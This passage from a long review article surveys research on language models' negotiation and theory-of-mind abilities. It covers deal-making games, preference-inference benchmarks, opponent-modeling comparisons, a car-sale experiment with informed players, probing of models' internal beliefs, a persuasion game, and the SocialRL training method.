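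Deal 1 has a Gini coefficient of 0.10 and Deal 2 has 0.11, so Deal 2 rates as slightly less fair, even though it is the one that all six parties would accept. This happens because the coefficient ignores the parties' minimums. The coefficient is more useful for spotting greedy players. For GPT-4o Mini, it rose from 0.14 in the ordinary game to 0.27 in the version with greedy instructions, but it hardly changed when one party had instructions to sabotage the talks.

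### Proposing a deal without negotiating

García and colleagues also tested whether the talks mattered by running a baseline without communication, in which the company is the only player. It receives the usual description of the game and its own scores, reasons once, and proposes a final deal. In a longer version, it revises its proposal over six calls.

With the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 80% of games with six parties. When run alone, it succeeded 80% of the time with six calls and 90% with one call. Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in 60% of games with six parties. When run alone, it always gave the same answer, which passed.

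The company can do this because the game's description reveals so much about what the other parties want. Every player can read that the cities want compensation and that the environmental group fears for the wildlife. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models to guess each party's favourite options before any talks, GPT-4 matched 61% of the true preferences. The other parties also don't vote. A program checks whether the company's last proposal meets their minimums, so they can affect the result only by influencing that proposal.

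A model playing alone still has to guess what the other parties want, so the baseline doesn't rule out that the game requires theory of mind. But general knowledge of what unions and environmental groups tend to want may be enough for that guess. The lone model never has to interpret an offer, revise its guess after a reply or plan for one. If it does as well as a model that negotiates, a good score is not evidence of those skills.

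This result depends on the prompt, however. With all five reasoning steps, GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 70% of games with six parties but 30% alone, while Qwen 32B succeeded every time in both settings. In the greedy version, Qwen succeeded in 30% of games with talks and none without them. García and colleagues are right that the ordinary game can be won without negotiating, but the talks may still help some models.

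A second baseline uses no language model. In the version by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, each party in turn changes the last proposal in its own favour, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. The baseline uses no information about what the other parties want, yet it succeeded in 63% of base games, compared with 55% for GPT-4o Mini in the same study. On three other games it scored 68% to 83%, while GPT-4o Mini scored 15% to 55%.

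The players also have little to optimise once they find a deal that passes. García and colleagues counted 77 acceptable deals, of which 62 were Pareto-optimal. (Their total is higher than 55 because it appears to include 22 unanimous deals in which the company needs the bonus to reach its minimum.) They suggest letting the parties vote and designing games in which acceptable deals differ more in quality. Another fix would be to give some parties unexpected preferences. For example, an environmental group could care most about jobs. A company that relied on the group's description would then propose the wrong deal, but could correct it by listening to the group.

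### Separating format from reasoning

The same doubt arose with self-play, where much of a small model's improvement may have come from learning to make legal moves. Researchers can reduce this doubt by having models choose from options instead of writing tagged text. In this game, a program could ask for one option per issue and accept only valid codes, so every answer would be one of the 720 deals. It could also request the private reasoning and the public message separately, as García and colleagues recommend, so that a missing tag would not expose the reasoning.

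Retries are another remedy. *game arena*, a toolkit in which language models play games, can prompt a model again after an illegal move, up to a limited number of times. The new prompt can be the same as the old one, or it can add that the move was illegal, with or without the reason. In a negotiation, the explanation should cover only the format. The company can be told that it forgot to choose a location, but not that the ministry would refuse, because that would give away what the test is meant to measure. Every model should get the same number of retries, and the results should include how many each model used.

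Researchers should also report invalid moves separately from bad ones. A final proposal may be unreadable, which is a format failure. It may give the company less than its own minimum, which suggests poor arithmetic. Or it may satisfy the company but fail because of the other parties, as Deal 3 does. Only this last kind of failure bears directly on theory of mind. When the company's final proposal was unreadable, the original program used the last readable one instead, so a format failure could count as a success.

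Studies should report success rates both for all games and for completed games alone, since the games a weak model completes may not be typical. A simple control that tells the model which deal to propose and counts how often it submits that deal correctly would show how much of the gap is due to format.

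## Asking models what the other side wants

A final score can't show whether a model understood the other side, so some researchers give a model the record of a negotiation and ask it what one of the players wants. The model picks from a list or fills in numbers. The meaning of a good result depends on how the researchers decided which answers were right. Some go by what the players said, and others by point tables that the players never showed each other.

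### Questions about two campers

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, built an early test of this kind from CaSiNo, a collection of negotiations between people. Two campsite neighbours divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each has a secret order of priority for the three goods and argues for them with reasons such as a large group or a cold dog. After each round, the model answers three kinds of question:

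- **Desire:** which good is agent 1's high, medium or low priority, given the conversation so far? The options are the three goods and "not given".
- **Belief:** what does agent 1 think agent 2's priorities are? The options are the same.
- **Intention:** which of nine purposes does a particular message serve, such as building rapport or finding out what the other player prefers? More than one can be right.

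There are 395 conversations and about 13,800 questions. A desire or belief answer counts only if all three priorities are right. For intentions, the score is an F1 score, which is high only if the model picks most of the right purposes and few wrong ones. These are the results, in per cent, when models reasoned step by step before answering:

| | Desire | Belief | Intention (F1) | All three kinds right | Desire right for a whole conversation |
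|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 16.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.3 | 24.2 | 30.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50.1 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 34.9 | 2.8 | 17.7 |
| People | 91.1 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 43.8 | 75.4 |

The models did much worse than people, especially at tracking a player's priorities through a whole conversation. The human scores come from a majority vote of three graduate students, so one person answering alone would probably do somewhat worse.

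Rewording the questions changed GPT-4's scores by more than the gap between GPT-4 and people. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 62.8% of desire questions right when one prompt asked about all three priorities, 40.0% when each priority had its own prompt, and 20.1% when it had to give a ranking. Some of its errors were failures of simple deduction rather than theory of mind. In these, GPT-4 correctly named a player's first and last priorities, then answered that the conversation gave no information about the middle one, although only one good was left.

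The answer key also may not match the players' real priorities. CaSiNo fixes these before the talks start, but Chan and colleagues had annotators label what the conversation had revealed so far. In one printed example, a player says they really need food, then settles for less food while still asking for all the firewood. The label for their top priority changes from food to firewood, though their real priorities can't have changed. In the same conversation, the labels for what each player believes about the other always match the labels for what the other wants, so a model could answer the belief questions without distinguishing beliefs from facts. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow what people say and imply about their needs, but not that it could spot a bluff.

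The smallest model in that study has 13 billion parameters. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated part of the test into four other languages and included three smaller models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). It also trained small models on the negotiation questions and tested them on belief questions about conversations that were not negotiations. Accuracy rose by roughly 10% to 50% over the untrained versions. This looks like transfer, though some of the gain may come from practice at answering this kind of question. The gain isn't specific to negotiation, because training on simple stories about characters with false beliefs also helped.

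### What three offers reveal

The campers explain what they need. A player that sends only offers reveals its priorities through what it gives up. Take player B from the book, hat and ball game, who values the book at 4 points, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. Suppose that B makes these three offers:

| Offer | B asks for | B has just given up | Sets of values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book, 2 hats, 3 balls | – | 14 |
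| 2 | Book, 3 balls | Both hats | 5 |
| 3 | Book, 2 balls | One ball | 4 |

A can learn from this if it assumes that B gives up whatever it values least. The second offer then implies that B values the two hats together no more than the book and no more than one ball. Only five of the 14 possible sets of values fit. The third offer implies that B values a ball no more than the book, which leaves four sets. In these, the book, each hat and each ball are worth 10, 0 and 0; 7, 0 and 1; 4, 0 and 2; or 2, 1 and 2.

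So A can infer that B cares little about hats, but not whether B values the book more than the three balls together. The book is worth more in two of the four sets and less in the other two. A's inferences could also be wrong if B is holding on to the book as a bluff.

A simpler, well-known program for this task is called Frequentist in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a player asks for the same amount of a good in two offers in a row, the program adds 1 − t to that good's score, where t is the fraction of the available time that has passed. It then estimates each good's weight as its share of the total score.

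Suppose B makes its second offer after 10% of the time and its third after 20%. B's demand for the book stays the same both times, so the book scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Its demand for the balls stays the same only the first time, so they score 0.9. The hats score 0.8 because B asks for none in both the second and third offers. The estimated weights are 50% for the book, 26% for the balls and 24% for the hats, but the true weights are 40%, 60% and 0%. The program doesn't distinguish between a good that B refuses to give up and one that B has already given up. A player that considers how much value B loses with each concession would not make that mistake.

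### Language models compared with counting

Kuru and colleagues tested whether eight language models could infer such weights better than programs like this one. The prompt describes the model as an expert negotiator and gives it one player's past offers, the time left at each offer, and a list of the issues and their options. The model must return a weight for each issue, with the weights adding up to 1, and a value between 0 and 1 for each option. A deal's estimated utility is the sum, over all issues, of the issue's weight multiplied by the value of the chosen option. A second program checks that no number is missing, which prevents most format failures.

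The prompt also includes a rule for reading the offers: early offers show what the player really wants, and issues on which the player often changes its offer matter less. This rule fitted the players, which were four programs that imitate the way people make concessions, mostly by starting high and gradually giving way. It is also close to the rule that Frequentist uses.

The players negotiated in five settings from earlier research: buying a car, planning a holiday, making an energy deal, dividing fruit, and a scenario called Island. Each setting has between 240 and 625 possible deals. The players' interests conflict most in Island, which has eight issues with two options each. The players held 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds, and the models estimated both sides' preferences in each negotiation.

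To score an estimate, the researchers used it to calculate the utility of every possible deal, then compared the results with the true utilities in two ways. The root mean squared error is the typical size of the mistake, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the estimate ranks the deals, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The table gives simple averages over the five settings, calculated from the published results. Scientist is a more cautious version of Frequentist that compares groups of offers instead of single ones.

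| Method | Rank correlation | Error | Rank correlation in Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Scientist | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
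| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Kuru and colleagues are generous to the models when they conclude that language models generally outperform the older methods in most settings. By rank correlation, the best of the eight models beat the better of the two older programs in two settings, tied with it in two and lost in Island. Frequentist, the simple counting program, had the highest average, but only because of Island. Over the other four settings, o4-mini averaged 0.77 and Frequentist just under 0.75.

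The language models look better on the error measure, but that measure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a setting with four equally important issues, each with four options worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, a program that gave every deal a utility of 0.5 would have an error of 0.19 without looking at any offers. Most of the models had a larger error than that. The values may be spread differently in the real settings, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to rely more on the rank correlations.

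The study shows that large models can extract a useful ranking from a short series of offers without being trained for the task. Kuru and colleagues argue that the task takes more than pattern recognition, but a program that only counts repeated requests did about as well as the best models, so a good score isn't evidence of theory of mind. A more informative test would leave the reading rules out of the prompt and use players like B, who mislead the counting program by giving up worthless goods first. It could also include small models, since none of the eight tested is known to be small.

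### Adding what the players say

In most negotiations, a player can learn about the other side's preferences from both offers and messages. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using them in a harder version of the six-party sports complex game. In one method, GPT-4.1 played the company and directly estimated how many points each option was worth to each of the other parties. In another, a program used Bayesian inference to estimate the points from offers alone. The program started with a list of possible preferences and raised or lowered the probability of each depending on how well it explained a party's offers.

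The third method also has GPT-4.1 turn messages into evidence for the program. Suppose the union gives jobs 50% of the weight under one hypothesis and 10% under another. If the union says jobs matter to it, the program treats that statement as five times as likely under the first hypothesis and shifts its estimate toward that hypothesis. The program assumes the parties are telling the truth.

The mean squared error was 163 for GPT-4.1's direct estimates, 189 for offers alone and 159 for offers and messages together. An error of 163 means a typical estimate was off by about 13 points per option, which is a lot when a party's favourite options on all five issues total only 100 points.

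For the environmental group, the direct estimates were much more accurate than estimates from offers alone (an error of 129 compared with 324), but for the mayor they were less accurate (167 compared with 112). Like the models that proposed a deal without negotiating, GPT-4.1 may have relied on general knowledge of what such groups want, while a mayor's priorities are harder to guess from the title. If so, the accuracy of an estimate partly depends on how stereotypical the party is.

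### The same transcript with a different reader

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, looked for another way a model could answer correctly without understanding the other side. They generated 40 scenarios, such as a job offer, with five issues each. The two sides want the same outcome on one issue and opposite outcomes on another. They differ in how much they care about two more, so they can trade those, and neither cares much about the last. Models from two unnamed families played 160 negotiations, with permission to mislead each other in half of them. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and had one model answer 2,880 sets of questions about what the players wanted.

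The negotiations ended in a deal 96.2% of the time. But only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-optimal, and 76.6% failed to give both sides what they wanted on the issue where they agreed. Picking at random from the deals both sides would accept gives similar figures, 1.1% and 75.2%.

When the model answered from a negotiator's point of view, it named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. It was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. This is surprising because the rules set this limit at 30% of the maximum for both sides, so the model would have been about right if it had assumed the partner's limit was the same as its own.

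The main experiment kept the partner's offers and claims the same and changed one other thing at a time:

| What changed | Versions compared | Partner's top priority named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own point table | Same priorities as the partner / opposed priorities | 66.6% / 51.6% |
| The partner's tone | Assertive / accommodating | 52.5% / 47.2% |
| A description of the partner | Senior / junior | 52.8% / 52.8% |

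In the first comparison, the model read the transcript as an outsider with its own stake in similar deals. It was not cast as one of the negotiators because giving a negotiator a new point table would have made that negotiator's earlier moves look strange, and the model might have reacted to the strange moves rather than to the new point values.

A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers with either table. The 15-point difference suggests that the model partly projected its own priorities onto the partner, which produces right answers when their priorities match. With the original table, an outside reader was right 53.8% of the time, close to the result with opposed priorities. This makes sense because the two negotiators in these scenarios never share a top priority, so projection was already causing errors. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy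 separately for players with similar and opposed preferences, since a test with mostly similar players will make a model look more perceptive than it is.

Some of the projection behind the 15 points might be a sensible guess, unless the prompt made clear that the two tables were unrelated. When a transcript leaves a partner's priorities unclear, one's own are weak evidence about them if people in similar positions tend to want similar things. Even if the guess was sensible, the model's answers depended on something other than the partner's behaviour.

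Li and colleagues also tested second-order theory of mind by asking what the partner thought the reader's top priority was. The model's answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the agents follow the conversation, which both sides can see, much better than the private preferences behind it.

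This result is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the table swap. Second-order theory of mind does require correctly predicting a mistaken belief, but the same model gave both the prediction and the partner's stated belief after reading the same transcript. The two answers would therefore often agree even if the model never considered the partner's point of view. Having a different model answer for the partner would help separate these explanations.

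It is also unclear how good 51.2% is, because nobody checked how much an ideal reader could learn from the transcripts. This audit grades answers against the players' real priorities but has no human scores for comparison. NegotiationToM has human scores, but it grades answers against what the players said. Grading both people and models against real priorities would show whether a model missed something or the information wasn't in the transcript.

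### Answering a question and thinking to ask it

A model that answers all these questions correctly might still not work out the answers while playing, or might not act on them, as happened with Llama 2 in rock, paper, scissors. A direct question supplies a step that the model would have to take on its own during a game.

Researchers can avoid this by scoring what a model does instead of what it answers. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) puts a model in situations such as an unmarked junction, where another car may intend to drive on or give way. The model sees only how the cars move. Always going ahead there causes collisions and always stopping leads to a standstill, so the model has to act on the other driver's likely intention. The best average success rate over three such situations was 68%. A similar test of bargaining could have two versions of B make different concessions and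 check whether A's offers change accordingly.

Prompting a model to consider the other side during play may not make it negotiate better. Hua and colleagues had their untrained 4-billion-parameter model write down its beliefs about the other player before each move, and it did not play better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models identified much of what their partners cared about, yet the final price depended mostly on the first offer.

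Few studies have tested small models, even with direct questions about what the other side wants. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have tried most methods for improving theory of mind only on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and the methods may not work on smaller ones, which tend to follow instructions less well. The three small models in *XToM* read conversations in which people talked about their needs, and none of the studies described here tested whether an untrained small model can work out hidden values from offers alone. A simple first test would be to show a model B's three offers and ask it to choose the good B cares about least.

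## From knowing the other side's preferences to a better deal

Giving a model the other side's preferences is one way to test whether it can use them to make good offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a team at Salesforce ran this test on large models and found that the informed side gained little or nothing.

### Buying a car with inside knowledge

In the Salesforce game, a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale: the price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Qwen3-235B plays both sides and reasons privately before each message.

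Each player has a private weight for every term, and its utility from a contract is the weighted sum of the terms. The weights change from game to game, but the buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. Utility is rescaled so that a player's ideal contract is worth 1 and the worst contract within its limits is worth 0. The outside option is also worth 0, so almost any permitted deal is better than none.

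The team ran 100 games in each of four conditions. An informed player saw a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The prompt also explained how to use the list: demand something in return for whatever the other side badly needs, and never give it away for free. These are the average utilities:

| Who was informed | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Games without a deal |
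|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's preferences raised the buyer's score by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance. Telling the buyer the seller's preferences barely changed either score. The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016.

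These averages appear to leave out games that ended without a deal. If those games count as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56 instead of rising. The failure rates are uncertain, since only 5% of uninformed games ended without a deal when the team ran that version again for another experiment.

When both sides knew each other's preferences, their joint total rose, and in the second experiment the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053. This would count as success if the players had been scored on their joint total. But each was supposed to maximise its own utility, and knowing the other side's preferences did not reliably help a player do that.

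### Concessions that bring nothing back

The researchers first checked whether the informed models had taken in the information. Another language model read their private reasoning and picked out each statement about what the other side wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements were correct. Because the answers were in the prompt, this result shows that the models read and mentioned them, but not that they could have inferred them.

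To see how the models used these beliefs, the team compared each offer with the same player's previous one. The concession score adds up how far the new offer moves towards what the player believes the other side wants, and ignores moves in the opposite direction. The own-gain score averages how far the offer moves in the player's preferred direction on the terms that matter most to it. Each term is on a scale from 0 to 1.

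Suppose the seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and cuts the price from 40,000 to 36,000 dollars. The seller's permitted range is 25,000 to 55,000 dollars, so it has conceded 4/30 of the range, or 0.13. If the seller cares most about price, trade-in and delivery, and changes nothing else, its own gain is −0.13/3, or −0.04. If it also asks for something in return by lowering the trade-in allowance from 5,000 to 2,000 dollars, on a range of 0 to 10,000, its own gain is (−0.13 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.06.

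The models seldom did this. When they made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had been given the other's preferences. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers did not make up for this with a higher price. The average price differed by less than 1,000 dollars between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

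The own-gain score can miss a good trade because it counts only returns that appear in the same offer as the concession. A seller might cut the price now and win a lower trade-in allowance two messages later. The score also weights a player's top terms equally. In the example, if price mattered three times as much to the seller as the trade-in, the seller would lose utility overall despite its positive own gain. The final utilities have neither problem, and they too show that informed sellers failed to benefit.

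### Planning each trade in advance

In a second experiment, the team tried to fix this by having both players complete a trade plan before every message, naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package that combined them. Among informed players, the share of games without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract hardly changed, going from 0.053 to 0.058. The seller's utility rose from 0.440 to 0.463 and the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

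One printed exchange suggests why the plans didn't help. The buyer offered to adjust the down payment to 15% in return for a trade-in allowance of 7,000 dollars. The seller replied that it could include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to 5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but instead of accepting or revising the buyer's trade, the seller proposed a different one that reversed the increase in the allowance. A plan for one message does not require a player to consider how the other side will answer.

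### Separating observation, belief and action

In a car sale with ten terms, it is hard to tell which next offer would have been best. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used simpler games in which they could calculate the best move, and they also examined the models' internal activity. Their main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B.

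In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, over several rounds. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability. The prompt lists the points for each combination of choices and all the earlier moves, but not this probability, and the model answers with a single letter.

Sobotka and colleagues measured what the model believed about its opponent by asking it and by training a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model just before it chooses. They call the probe's estimate an internal belief, but the term means only that the information can be read from those numbers, not that the model uses it.

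The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four of five tests across three games. To check that the probe wasn't doing the inference itself, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the game record. This formula was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which takes little more than counting. On harder questions, such as which of two types the opponent was, the probe beat chance and the formula did not. The models had therefore inferred things about their opponents that they did not always state correctly.

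Models formed less accurate beliefs from what they observed when they had to combine several inferences. When the two types of opponent differed only in how often they played A, the larger models' beliefs about the type were correct more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

The models also learned less from each new move as a game went on. In one prompt, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. Seeing an A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Early on, the models' internal beliefs changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between their actual and correct updates was less than half its starting value. In Llama, the opponent's first and most recent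 moves were also the easiest to read from its internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. If the same happens in a negotiation, a model could miss concessions the other side makes halfway through.

Llama earned only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Playing the best reply to its own internal belief would have gained it 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Across the three models, best replies to internal beliefs would have raised the expected score in about 95% of games. Best replies to the models' stated beliefs would also have helped, so a failure to put internal beliefs into words does not fully explain the lost score.

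However, beliefs don't explain all of this gap. The researchers drew the points at random, and in half of all such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In their printed example, B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so a player that chooses A has failed to compare the numbers, whatever it believes about the opponent. The models also had a bias towards the letter A. They often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B.

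Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the internal beliefs affected play by altering the models' internal activity to shift a belief about the opponent. This moved the choice in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt affected the models' choices more, but it didn't consistently raise their scores.

A good choice didn't always require an accurate belief, either. In the hardest version, Llama had to infer the opponent's type from two tables of points. It chose the best reply 94% of the time, even though its beliefs about the type were less accurate than in the simplest version. The researchers suggest that it may have reacted directly to the past moves without working out the type.

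Newer models do better in the simplest games. For GPT-5.4 mini, a best reply to its stated beliefs would have raised the score in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

The researchers left small models out of the main experiments because these often broke the rules or the answer format. They did test the beliefs of Qwen3 8B and found that, as with larger models in the same family, its internal beliefs were usually more accurate than its stated ones. But the researchers did not report whether the model acted on these beliefs, so the result shows only that a small model can hold useful information about an opponent.

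### Choosing what to reveal

A player can also use its knowledge of another agent to change what that agent believes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* with a persuasion game called MindGames. The game requires a player to find out what someone wants and then act on the answer, though it doesn't involve dividing resources.

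A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, such as policies on AI. Each proposal can raise or lower three things, for example safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader can send up to eight messages and can't state anything false, so it has to choose which facts to reveal.

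Suppose that the target likes all three things and gives a proposal 1 point for each known increase and −1 for each known decrease. The persuader wants it to choose A:

| What the target knows | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that C raises trust | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

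The persuader has to reveal two facts and withhold the other two. Praising A alone would only tie it with C. Telling the target everything makes it choose B, and no later message can change that choice.

The target is a program that always picks the proposal with the most points by its own values. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks about its knowledge or values, but volunteers nothing. In one condition, the persuader sees the target's knowledge and values from the start and can win with a single message. In the other, it has to ask the target for this information.

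The 2025 study compared 124 people with several models, mainly o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), added the newer o3. Most results come from about 200 games per condition. A player who revealed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time, and the researchers used 10% as a cautious estimate of chance.

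| Persuader | Wins when the target's state is given | Wins when the persuader must find it out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | Not reliably above 10% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 70% | Similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B | 20% or less | Similar to o1-preview |

The reasoning models did much better than people when they had the information and worse when they had to get it themselves. People did about equally well in both conditions, and the difference could be due to chance. Their averages are low partly because some people never won a game. Others won most or all of theirs.

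The models' main mistake was to reveal facts before they knew which ones would help. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. In games where it had to find out the target's state, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. With that many disclosures, o3 won about as often as someone revealing facts at random.

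Moore and colleagues also tested whether different prompts would help the models, with 20 games per prompt. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences did not raise success rates. After reading a complete example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of the time. When it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, instead of writing freely, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it had the information from the start. It could therefore gather and use information, but seldom did so in open conversation.

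The new prompts led the models without long reasoning, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, to ask more questions, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often. These models had also done poorly when the prompt gave them the target's knowledge and values, so learning to ask the right questions would not be enough for a small model like Llama.

A persuader can still succeed with people without these skills. The 2026 study replaced the program with human targets, who played a role with assigned values in the first experiment and acted on their own views in the second. In both experiments, o3 persuaded them more often than human persuaders did, though the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders were given the target's state. People may respond to confident arguments or reveal what they want without being asked. The role-players also made mistakes, and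 the researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's choice before the conversation did not fit the assigned values.

### Too little planning or too much agreement

Models may fail to use what they know about the other side's preferences because they don't plan. To get a better deal from a buyer who badly wants a certain interior, a seller has to predict how the buyer will respond if the seller holds it back, and what the seller could then ask for. But a model may work this out and still give way. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and a helpful assistant that learns what someone wants will tend to provide it.

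The car sale gives mixed evidence for a general tendency to agree. Both Qwen and DeepSeek sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, and a better description of the buyer's wishes did not help them charge for meeting those wishes. But when Qwen played the buyer, it moved its offers away from what it believed the seller wanted. A general tendency to agree should have affected both roles. Qwen may instead have learned from its training text that salespeople try to please customers.

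The prompts also told both players that making a deal was important and that any deal better than the outside option was better than no deal. In the last stage of the talks, the prompts told each player to accept any such offer. Some of the accommodating behaviour may therefore come from these instructions rather than from training.

MindGames fits the planning explanation better. A wish to please the target would not stop a model from asking what the target likes. It might lead a model to reveal too much, but o1-preview was good at holding facts back when it knew which ones to withhold. It also succeeded when it chose from a fixed set of actions, which suggests that it lacked the habit of planning in conversation more than the ability. Moore and colleagues also mention limits on working memory and the target's terse, uncooperative replies as possible causes of o3's failure.

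Neither explanation applies to the two-action games, where the opponent plays with fixed probabilities whatever the model does. The models had nobody to please and no future reply to plan for, yet they often chose the worse action. Having to answer immediately with a single letter may be part of the reason, but it can't explain the car sale, where the models reasoned before every message.

A small change to the book, hat and ball game could separate a failure to plan from a tendency to agree. Suppose A offers B only the book, which is worth 4 points to B. In one version, this is the last round and B's outside option is worth 8 points. In the other, the outside option is worth 0, but B can make a final counteroffer, as in the two-round game described earlier, and get 8 points after the shrinkage. Refusing is worth 8 points in both versions, but only the second requires B to look ahead to see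 this.

| Why refusing is worth 8 | B doesn't plan | B tends to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The outside option is 8 | Refuses | Accepts |
| B can make a better counteroffer | Accepts | Accepts |

If a model refused when the 8 points were stated but accepted when it had to work them out, planning would be the problem. If it accepted both times, it would have a tendency to agree, and it might also be unable to plan. Researchers could test whether it can plan by asking the model, as an outside adviser, how many points B could get by refusing. A correct answer would show that it could look ahead but accepted anyway when it was the player.

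The prompt should not say that deals are important. In some games, accepting should be the better choice, so that a model can't succeed by refusing every deal. Each game requires only one decision and no long conversation, so researchers could run the test hundreds of times on a small model, before and after training it to negotiate.

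## SocialRL, a small model trained to negotiate

In August 2026, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented SocialRL, a method for training language models to bargain on behalf of a user. They used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, in six games, two of which involve dividing resources. After training, the model's average score matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But most of the improvement came from haggling over prices, and only about 7% from dividing resources.

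### The six games

In every game, the players exchange free-text messages and formal offers, which they can accept or reject. Each player has private information and gets a single reward between 0 and 1 when the game ends.

| Game | What the players settle | Private information | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | Points per object | A high score for that pool |
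| CaSiNo | Who gets which food, water and firewood | Order of priority | A high score for that scenario |
| Job Interview | Salary, holiday, position, workplace and company | Weight of each term | A high score for that scenario |
| Craigslist | The price of an advertised item | The buyer's target price | A price near one's own end of the range |
| Marketplace | The price of a product | Each side's limit | A price near the seller's limit |
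| Calendar | The time of a meeting | The value of each time slot | A slot the user likes |

CaSiNo is the camping game that Chan and colleagues used for their questions about desires and beliefs. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) designed it because people dividing books, hats and balls in Deal or No Deal had nothing to talk about and did little more than trade offers. Campers can give reasons for what they want. The players divide nine packages, three of each kind. Each package is worth 5 points to a player if it is their first priority, 4 if second and 3 if third, so all nine are worth 36. If either player walks away, both get 5 points.

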